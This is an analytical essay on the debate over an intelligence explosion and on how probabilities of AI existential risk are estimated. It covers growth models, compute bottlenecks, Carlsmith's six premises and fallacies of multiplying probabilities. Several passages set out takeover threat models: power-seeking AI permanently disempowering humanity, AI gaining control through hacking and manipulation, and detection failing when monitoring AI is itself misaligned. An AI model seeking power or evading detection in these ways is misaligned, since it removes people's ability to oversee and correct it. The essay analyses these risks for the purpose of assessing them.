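Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than 40 drugs approved by US regulators in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He argues that using machines as researchers would not solve this problem,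 because it lies in the subject and not in the people who study it.

Bottlenecks can also slow growth. If AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For instance, a project with nine months of programming and a month-long training run would still take at least a month. New chips require mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad thinks it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

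Accelerating growth also faces physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together makes overheating harder to avoid. Growth in hardware must therefore end at some point, but not necessarily before AI becomes dangerous. Better software might also get much more out of the same chips.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for oil. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but he doubts anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

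However, whether a gain is linear can depend on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of chess strength, are logarithmic. An extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every decade is improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in its odds. Neither critics nor supporters can therefore establish how fast growth is by choosing the scale that suits them. A better test for an intelligence explosion is how much AI research a system can do, since that determines how quickly the next system arrives.

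### When ideas get harder to find but growth still accelerates

Several recent studies address this with a model of invention that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

*dA*/*dt* = δ *R*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>

- *A* is the level of technology. In the simplest version for AI, it is efficiency, meaning how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. *dA*/*dt* is how fast it rises.
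- *R* is research effort, such as the number of equally good researchers at work.
- δ is a fixed number that converts effort into progress.
- λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size can achieve the same percentage growth for ever. If β is 1, the percentage growth that it can achieve halves each time *A* doubles.

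With a fixed human workforce and β above zero, percentage growth slows, as Thorstad expects. But suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time *A* doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*. If no work is duplicated, λ is 1 and the equation becomes

*dA*/*dt* = *k* *A*<sup>2 − β</sup>

where *k* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*<sup>1 − β</sup>. It rises over time if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1.

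Researchers usually express this threshold in terms of the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When λ = 1, *r* = 1/β. The table is based on the assumption that the first doubling takes six months.

| Returns, *r* | Effort per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time to an 8-fold gain | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
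|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | 16 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 18 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | 22 months | 148 months |

Ideas get harder to find in every row. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more effort than the one before, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes less time. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 55 months. At *r* = 0.8, the effort required grows faster than the number of researchers, so each doubling takes longer than the one before.

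Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an intelligence explosion. Thorstad's fishing argument shows that β is above zero, but he would have to show that β is above 1 to rule out acceleration in this model. He is right that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles, but the number of AI researchers also compounds.

In his figures for Moore's law, research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times, so the returns were roughly 5 doublings per doubling of effort. This is one of his main examples of declining research productivity, yet it is far above the threshold. The eighteenfold rise is therefore not enough on its own to infer a slowdown. Chip design will not necessarily explode either, because factories take years to build and a chip with more transistors does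 not supply proportionally more research.

Assuming that λ is 1 favours an explosion. Copies of one AI model share its blind spots, and running five copies of a chatbot rarely produces ideas that are five times as good. But a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept weaker candidates, whereas every copy of its best researcher would be as able as the original, and copies can work on different problems. If β stays at 0.83, as in the top row, but duplication reduces λ to 0.7, the returns fall from 1.2 to 0.84 and growth slows.

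The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately, but designing, training and testing each new system takes time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero, and describes such shrinking as very unlikely. Ruling out infinite growth does not show that progress would be manageable, because growth could still be extremely fast. If each round doubled efficiency and took at least a month, efficiency could rise 4,096-fold in a year.

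### Whether experiments would hold up AI researchers

AI research also needs computing power for experiments. If chips are scarce, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers can make up for limited computing power, for example by designing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

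Plentiful research labour can make up for scarce computing power if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1. If σ is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits research output. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and the number of researchers then rises 100-fold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research output rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it less than doubles, however many researchers are added.

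In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion with σ above 1 requires only that returns to research exceed the threshold described above. With σ below 1, it requires ideas to become *easier* to find as technology advances. They find this second condition fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of computing power and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the relative prices of the two changed. One version of the model uses total computing power for research and puts σ at 2.58, which allows an explosion. The other measures how many experiments a company can run at nearly the scale of its largest models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. This version puts σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate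 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

The 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming a constant number of large experiments, which could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is not very stable either. It fell to 0.89, below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

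Bottlenecks are a serious objection, but a scarce input does not necessarily stall progress. How much bottlenecks matter depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

### A model with partial automation

The calculation with *r* assumed that AI does all the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could accelerate while people still do part of the work and the supply of chips and human staff does not grow. The paper distinguishes improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

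An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but the project is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. Improving capability alone lets AI do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them.

Both kinds of improvement must therefore have returns above 1. Tadepalli calculates the returns for efficiency by dividing its growth rate by that of research effort. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, while the number of staff at leading companies rises about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. The returns are 1.33/1.24 = 1.07, just above the threshold.

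For capability, he combines the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He then counts only the progress from better software, not from more chips, and gets returns of 3.45. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, shorter than the 4.3 months he used. Using it would raise the returns further, but efficiency would still limit growth.

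The efficiency estimate is an average of four studies that disagree widely. The last column below shows the returns if each study were correct and research effort grew at the rate Tadepalli assumes.

| What became more efficient | Gain per year | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Running publicly downloadable models at a fixed score on science questions, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Training language models to a fixed standard, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
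| Training image classifiers to a fixed standard | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training, counting only gains that do not depend on its scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the top row half the weight because AI researchers' output depends on the cost of running models, not of training them. But this estimate is based on the prices of a few models over a short period. The bottom row raises the worry that efficiency gains might dwindle in an explosion limited to a fixed number of chips, if most past gains became large only because companies trained ever larger models.

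The result also depends on what counts as research effort. If it includes computing power for experiments as well as staff, effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year and the efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80, which is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown.

Tadepalli allowed for this uncertainty by drawing values for six inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges that reflect the published evidence. Efficiency passed the threshold in 56% of the draws and capability in 85%, but both passed in only 49%. That last figure is the share of draws that meet the conditions for an explosion in one model, and different ranges would change it. As Tadepalli says, it is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

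The model makes three simplifications that could change the result. It leaves out experiments, so it cannot represent the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu studied. It treats better judgement about what to research only as extra efficiency, so it does not fully account for AI whose judgement surpasses that of the best people. It also assumes that some tasks always require people, although some experts expect almost complete automation within a few years. Leaving out experiments makes an explosion look more likely, while the other two simplifications may make it look less likely.

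Growth might accelerate only slowly after crossing the threshold. If we apply returns of 1.07 to the fully automated case, each doubling takes 0.96 times as long as the last, so a thousandfold gain, which is about ten doublings, takes about as long as eight doublings at the initial pace. But Tadepalli's 95% range for the efficiency returns runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At the top of that range, infinitely many doublings would take about as long as three at the initial pace. At the bottom, each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last.

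Better measurements would narrow the range, but they would still describe returns at today's level of technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that a shortfall at one stage can be made up later, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm or exclude an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens afterwards. Thorstad's complaint about generalising from Turing therefore applies equally to a sceptic who measures returns of 0.8 today and concludes that progress will always slow.

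### How much acceleration the threat argument needs

Defenders of the singularity hypothesis have replied to Thorstad by separating a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, growth keeps accelerating until machines are many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The weak version requires only that AI systems doing AI research produce a large advance in a short time, even if progress then slows. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's capabilities fast enough to matter for safety.

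Thorstad's objections have much less force against the weak version. He concedes that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. In the calculation with *r*, an 8-fold gain took 16 months when growth was accelerating and 22 months when it was slowing, a small difference compared with the one for a 1,000-fold gain. His example of a bottleneck allowed a tenfold speed-up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that a tenfold speed-up, even with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers. Safety research might not keep up, and a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

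The weak version is easier to defend because it claims less, but evidence for it does not support the strong version. A tenfold speed-up would not by itself make a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. The weak version is also a factual claim that needs its own evidence, since bottlenecks might limit the speed-up to a factor of two or three.

Threat arguments differ in how much they depend on this assumption. The version that Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, needs something close to the strong hypothesis. In it, one project pulls ahead so quickly that its machine can impose its will on the world before anyone else catches up. Gradual progress would give rivals time to compete and people time to notice problems and respond.

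Other versions of the argument do not assume an intelligence explosion. The slow version of step 4 could happen at a steady rate of progress. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI does not depend on an explosion, and neither do the scenarios in which smaller harms gradually weaken institutions or people use AI as a weapon. Refuting the singularity hypothesis would not refute any of these.

Thorstad welcomes arguments that do not assume an intelligence explosion, but thinks their supporters have two additional things to show. They must explain how machines could gain control while people and rival systems have time to react. They must also show that more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and manipulating people, would be enough to destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. This is a demanding standard, since even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon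 would probably not come close to doing either.

He adds that a slower threat may also be more distant, in which case later generations would have more knowledge and money to deal with it. That would be a reason to wait if the threat were many decades away, but a slower threat could still arrive sooner than that. At the rate of progress METR currently measures, AI would reach a time horizon of a working year in less than two years, even without further acceleration.

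## Multiplying and adding the probabilities of many steps

If each of the four steps of the threat argument had a probability of 80%, and the steps were independent, meaning that the truth of one did not change the probability of the others, the chance that all four were true would be only 41%. Critics say that supporters overlook this because a vivid story makes the whole sequence feel likely. Supporters answer that critics exploit the multiplication by splitting the argument into so many steps that the product has to be small.

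### The conjunction fallacy

A conjunction is a claim that several things are all true. It cannot be more probable than any one of them, but people often judge that it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an imaginary woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second option, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

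Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But when Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% still made the mistake.

Professionals make this error too. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average probability of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations.

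A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can mislead readers in the same way. Each event comes with a cause, so the story becomes more convincing as it goes on, but every added detail makes it less probable. If a story has ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true.

However, the ending can be much more probable than the story. If 20 mutually exclusive stories each have a 1% chance and all end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is at least 20%. A story may also reveal a route to the ending that the reader had not thought of, which is a good reason to raise the ending's estimated probability. The mistake is to give the story a higher probability than its ending, and readers can make it just as easily with a detailed story about how humanity keeps control of AI.

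### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to assign probabilities to the steps is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Carlsmith released in 2021. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that also make plans and understand how power would help them. Each probability below is for the period up to 2070 and is conditional on the premises above it being true.

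| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in such ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
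| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives reasons for each figure. He puts the third premise at only 40% partly because ordinary testing should expose many problems before anyone deploys a system. For the fifth, he points out that about six Hurricane Katrinas would cost $1 trillion, and that damage on this scale is very far from the defeat of humanity.

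By May 2022 Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10%. Alex Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, found no published explanation of which figures had changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the third figure from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% gives 10.6%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Someone who is certain of the first two premises and accepts his other four figures should put the risk at 9.9%.

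He also worried more generally that his argument felt like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are usually wrong. This is the worry about detailed stories again, but each added premise already lowers the product of the probabilities. Anyone who lowers it further because the argument is specific risks counting the same doubt twice.

### When multiplication gives the right answer

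Multiplying is exact if each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps. Suppose an airport cancels 10% of its morning flights and 10% of its evening flights. Snow that stops the morning flight often stops the evening one too. If the evening flight has an 80% chance of cancellation on days when the airport has cancelled the morning one, the chance that both are cancelled on the same day is 10% × 80% = 8%, not 10% × 10% = 1%.

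The same mistake produces a larger error in a longer argument. Suppose that each of six premises, taken alone, has a probability of 60%. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.6<sup>6</sup>, or about 4.7%. But suppose they share a cause, such as how well companies and governments deal with new dangers, which is equally likely to give every premise a probability of 90% or 30%. Each premise still has an overall probability of 60%, but the chance that all six are true is now (0.9<sup>6</sup> + 0.3<sup>6</sup>)/2, or about 27%.

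| Premise | Probability given the earlier ones, if independent | Probability given the earlier ones, with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 84% |
| 4 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 89% |
| 6 | 60% | 90% |
| All six | 4.7% | 27% |

In the coin example, each premise that turns out true is evidence that the coin landed heads, which makes the next premise more likely. Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives the right answer. Someone who uses 60% for every premise multiplies correctly but starts with the wrong probabilities.

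Dependence between premises can also make the product of their probabilities smaller. A disaster that costs $1 trillion might frighten governments into acting, which would make Carlsmith's fifth premise less likely. But it would also show that earlier warnings had failed to make them act, which would make the premise more likely. Carlsmith considers both possibilities, and anyone estimating the conditional probability has to weigh them against each other.

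### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an argument a "multiple stage fallacy" when it makes something look improbable by listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. One of his examples is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win.

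One surprise is weak evidence against a forecast, since events with a 2% probability happen one time in fifty. Yudkowsky's better point is that anyone who had seen Trump survive five stages would have had strong evidence that the theory behind the forecast was wrong, and should have given him much more than a 50% chance at the sixth. People find it hard to imagine in advance what they would learn from the earlier stages, so they tend to give probabilities for the later ones that fit their present view of the world.

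People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. Suppose six steps each have a true conditional probability of 97%, so their product is 83%. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step will get at most 26%. If each step is then split in two, the same limit lowers the estimate to at most 7%, although nothing about the world has changed.

The name "fallacy" is a little unfair, because the multiplication is valid and some events do need many things to happen. Carlsmith recognises both biases, and adds that a catastrophe could occur even if some of his premises were false. Somebody might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. If his figures are right, his product is therefore a lower bound on the total risk from power-seeking AI, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But he warns that using very few premises can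 make it hard to see how much has to go wrong.

### Whether one success is enough for survival

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of safety, any one of which would save humanity:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- People ban research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
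- People reliably detect and disable any systems that do have such goals.

Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5<sup>4</sup> = 6.25%.

Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, argues by contrast in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that survival requires several successes and that a failure at any of them can lead to catastrophe. In his view, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisation that builds the AI has to manage it safely, and there has to be a plan for using it that prevents anyone else from destroying the world. He puts the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, not counting misuse.

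If four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of being met, the probability of catastrophe is 6.25% when any one of them is enough for survival, but 93.75% when survival requires all four. The most important disagreement is therefore about which conditions would be enough. A scientific barrier would be enough by itself, but a reliable method of alignment would not, because a careless developer might not use it.

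A reasonable model will probably need both structures. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody builds extremely powerful AI, a 60% chance of finding a reliable method of alignment and, if one is found, a 50% chance that every developer uses it. If somebody does build such AI, the chance that some dangerous system exists is then 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%. If people have a 40% chance of stopping that system in time, the probability of catastrophe is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 29%.

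Arguments like Soares's are open to the same objections as arguments that multiply the probabilities of many steps towards catastrophe. Suppose survival requires three successes, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of survival is 12.5%. If a coin toss instead sets all three chances at 90% or all three at 10%, each success still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of survival is 36.5%. Ignoring a shared cause makes whichever outcome the author has divided into steps look too unlikely, which was catastrophe in the earlier example and is survival here. Reluctance to give high probabilities has the same effect.

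If four routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, and no two can occur together, the chance of at least one is 40%. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 34%. If all four depend entirely on the same failure, it is 10%.

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies the idea of many routes to an earlier step in the argument. It lists several advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, and says any one of them would be enough for AI to quickly outperform people in science and engineering. A long list is persuasive only if each advantage would be enough by itself. Speed alone may not be enough if a system has to wait for experiments.

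Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how much the probability of catastrophe can depend on which layers are listed. He argues that people would probably use AI to watch over AI, so if alignment has failed, many methods of detection will have failed too. If half of the ways detection could work depend on aligned AI, its chance of working falls from 50% to 25%, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. He then allows for layers nobody has thought of. One unknown layer with a 50% chance of working would halve the original 6.25% to 3.1%, and four would reduce it to 0.4%.

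The link between alignment and detection matters, but the original 50% was already conditional on alignment having failed, so a careful estimate would have included that link. The other changes come from dividing ignorance into more parts, as with Bob's restaurants. Grossi himself concludes that there is no sensible way to put a number on unknown layers. He adds that layers can interfere with one another. For example, a failed attempt to ban AI research might still slow safety work, leaving people with outdated methods when powerful AI arrives.

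### Bates's model and the choice of average

Carlsmith's figures are single numbers, although he was very unsure of them. In 2022 Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, tried to account for such uncertainty. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probabilities of six similar steps, assuming that somebody invents human-level AI. A computer then randomly picked one answer to each question, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

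Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The results cluster at the low end because one low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers to the other questions can't offset it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that unchanged. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and gave 1.6% as the best single estimate. Multiplying the average answers to the six questions had given 18.7%.

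The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 and a 1% chance means odds of 1/99. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 products is about 9.7%, six times as high, so the reported figure depends largely on the choice of average.

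Suppose a fair coin decides whether you draw a ball from an urn with 1 red ball in 100 or from one with 49 red balls in 100. Over many rounds you will draw red 25% of the time, which is the ordinary average of the two probabilities. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9%, and anyone who offered bets at that figure would lose money. So if the 5,000 products stand for different worlds we might be living in, as Bates says, the ordinary average is the right one.

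The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when it combines several people's forecasts of the same event. But most of the 5,000 products mix answers from several people, so they don't represent anyone's opinion. This matters because someone who is worried about one step tends to be worried about the others. If half of the respondents had answered 90% to every question and the other half 30%, the ordinary average of their own products would be 27%. Mixing their answers at random would reduce it to 4.7%, exactly as ignoring the coin did. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

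The answers also don't show how many possible worlds are safe. One person might answer 50% because she thinks the outcome depends on luck. Another might answer 50% because he thinks alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or nearly impossible, with a 99% risk. Their answers are the same, but only he thinks we may already be in a low-risk world.

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, awarded the essay a third prize in a 2023 contest for challenges to its views. The judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries, according to Schukraft in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, so the prize does not settle the dispute over averages. Bates's more lasting point is that a single number can hide a large disagreement. Someone who expects the risk to be either negligible or enormous has a strong reason to find out which before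 spending money on reducing it.

### Multiplying reasons for doubt

To argue that AI will probably not destroy humanity, Richard Hanania listed eight reasons why people who predict doom might be wrong, gave each a probability, and multiplied the chances that each one fails. To illustrate with round numbers, if eight independent reasons each have a 25% chance of being correct, and any one of them would be enough to save us, the chance that all eight fail is 0.75<sup>8</sup>, or about 10%.

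A pessimist can use the same arithmetic. If there are eight independent ways for AI to destroy humanity, each with a 25% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 90%. Either side can push its estimate further in its favor just by thinking of a ninth item.

Reasons for doubt are rarely independent. "AI will be easy to align" and "AI will turn out to be kind" are partly the same reason, so listing both counts the overlap twice. Suppose a single coin toss sets the chance that each of the eight reasons is correct, at 45% for all of them or 5% for all of them. The average is still 25%, but the chance that all eight are wrong rises from 10% to 34%. A reason may also be correct without being enough. For example, several AI systems might keep one another in check for a time but still eventually leave people without power.

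A long list can also have the opposite fault, because humanity may survive for an unlisted reason even if every listed one fails. The product is then an upper limit on the risk, provided that each listed reason would be enough on its own and the probabilities account for any dependence between the reasons.

### Checking the steps

A reader can check whether a figure is conditional by asking the author to assume that the earlier steps have happened and explain why the figure is still right. Naming possible shared causes helps. If the competence of governments affects three steps, the author can calculate the product once for competent governments and once for incompetent ones, then average the two results, weighted by how likely each kind of government is.

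A direct estimate of the conclusion can reveal that the steps leave out some routes to it. When Bates asked respondents for the overall risk, their average answer was 23.2%, while multiplying their average answers for the steps gave 18.7%. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least partly expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Omitted routes could explain the gap, but so could step estimates that were not properly conditional, or direct guesses that were too high. The steps also showed where people disagreed, which a direct guess cannot do. Most of the difference between the experts' product and the product for all respondents came from the question of whether a system that could cause great damage would go on to disempower humanity.

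It also helps to divide the argument into different steps and estimate again. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces his six premises to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%. This is a weak check, as he acknowledges, because he was used to thinking about the original six and tried to keep his figures consistent. Someone who has already settled on an answer can usually find a set of steps that produces it. A better check would have someone who expects a different answer choose the steps, and people who have not seen the earlier result estimate the probabilities.

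## Where the probabilities come from, and who bears the burden of proof

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps correctly still requires estimates of those probabilities. There is no record of how often machines more capable than people have overpowered people, because such machines have never existed. Many critics therefore regard any figure for the risk as a guess. Some go further and say that people who warn of the danger must prove it, and that everyone else may ignore it until they do.

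### Arguments from ignorance

An argument from ignorance treats a lack of proof that something is true as proof that it is false. Suppose a father and daughter want to cross a frozen lake. The father says the ice will hold them because nobody has shown it to be too thin. The daughter says it will break because nobody has shown it to be thick enough. If nobody has measured the ice, both premises are true, but the conclusions cannot both be true, so this form of argument is invalid. Someone who says AI is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous is reasoning like the father, and someone who says AI will kill us because nobody has shown how to make it safe is reasoning like the daughter.

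A lack of evidence for a danger makes the danger less likely if people have looked where they would probably have found some. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ice is too thin somewhere along a route, and that drilling test holes would reveal a thin patch 80% of the time. If the drilling reveals nothing, the chance that the ice is too thin falls to (0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. If nobody drills, it stays at 30%. Similarly, the fact that no AI system has yet overpowered humanity is reassuring about future systems only if a dangerous system's weaker predecessors would probably have visibly tried to do so.

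The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence. It determines what people should do when the evidence is inconclusive, but it doesn't change how likely anything is. A guide who wants to lead schoolchildren across a frozen lake should have to show that the ice is thick enough, while an official who wants to ban skating there should have to show that it is too thin, even though the ice is the same. With AI, a company that builds a possibly dangerous machine exposes other people to the risk, and a government that forbids the machine restricts other people's freedom, so each side can claim that the other bears the burden.

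In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) places the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion. Present systems improve at objectives that people set for them, and he asks how such a process could produce a new framework like general relativity. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but he also makes a prediction of his own: for the foreseeable future, people, not AI agents, will make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas. The lack of an explanation does not establish that prediction.

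He does offer an analogy to the seventy-year effort to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals, which has produced components but no working whole. This is some reason to expect difficulty. However, unlike the chemists, who had no partly living cell to start from, AI researchers already have a working process of improvement, and AI systems can take over their tasks one at a time.

### Past frequencies, tested models and track records

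The best-known case against numerical estimates is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only through past frequencies, a reliable model or a good track record, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added that the newer estimates are no more rigorous.

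An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the accidents of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which is accurate enough for insurance. For AI, forecasters have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that every event is unique to some degree, but consider either event far more unusual than a war or an election.

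A good model can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact must be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable model for AI. Some researchers have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but their assumptions are much shakier, and the estimates have no bearing on whether people would lose control of it.

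Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can detect from a forecaster's record whether they overestimate the chances of very rare events. Accuracy is commonly measured by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.01<sup>2</sup> = 0.0001. Saying 60% instead of 65% about an ordinary event that does happen adds 0.0375 to the penalty, as much as 375 such mistakes about rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two perfectly informed forecasters, one of whom never goes below 1%, and calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the difference to show reliably in their Brier scores.

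This conclusion is too strong, because there is an easier check than comparing overall scores. If a forecaster correctly assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will happen. If none does, the forecaster's 1% is probably too high. But the check requires hundreds of rare events whose outcomes are known within a few years, and a forecaster who passes it for floods and earthquakes may still be unreliable about AI. So the lack of comparable cases is a more serious problem than the scoring.

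Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. One reason they give is that the logarithmic score, another common rule, infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range. They correct this in a footnote, since forecasters do best under the rule by reporting the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or practically zero should say 1%. That is not an overestimate, because it is the right figure for a bet, as with the two urns of red balls.

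### Whether a decision can do without a number

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They favour forecasts of AI milestones, and Narayanan advises a panel that makes them. They object only to basing public policy on estimates of existential risk.

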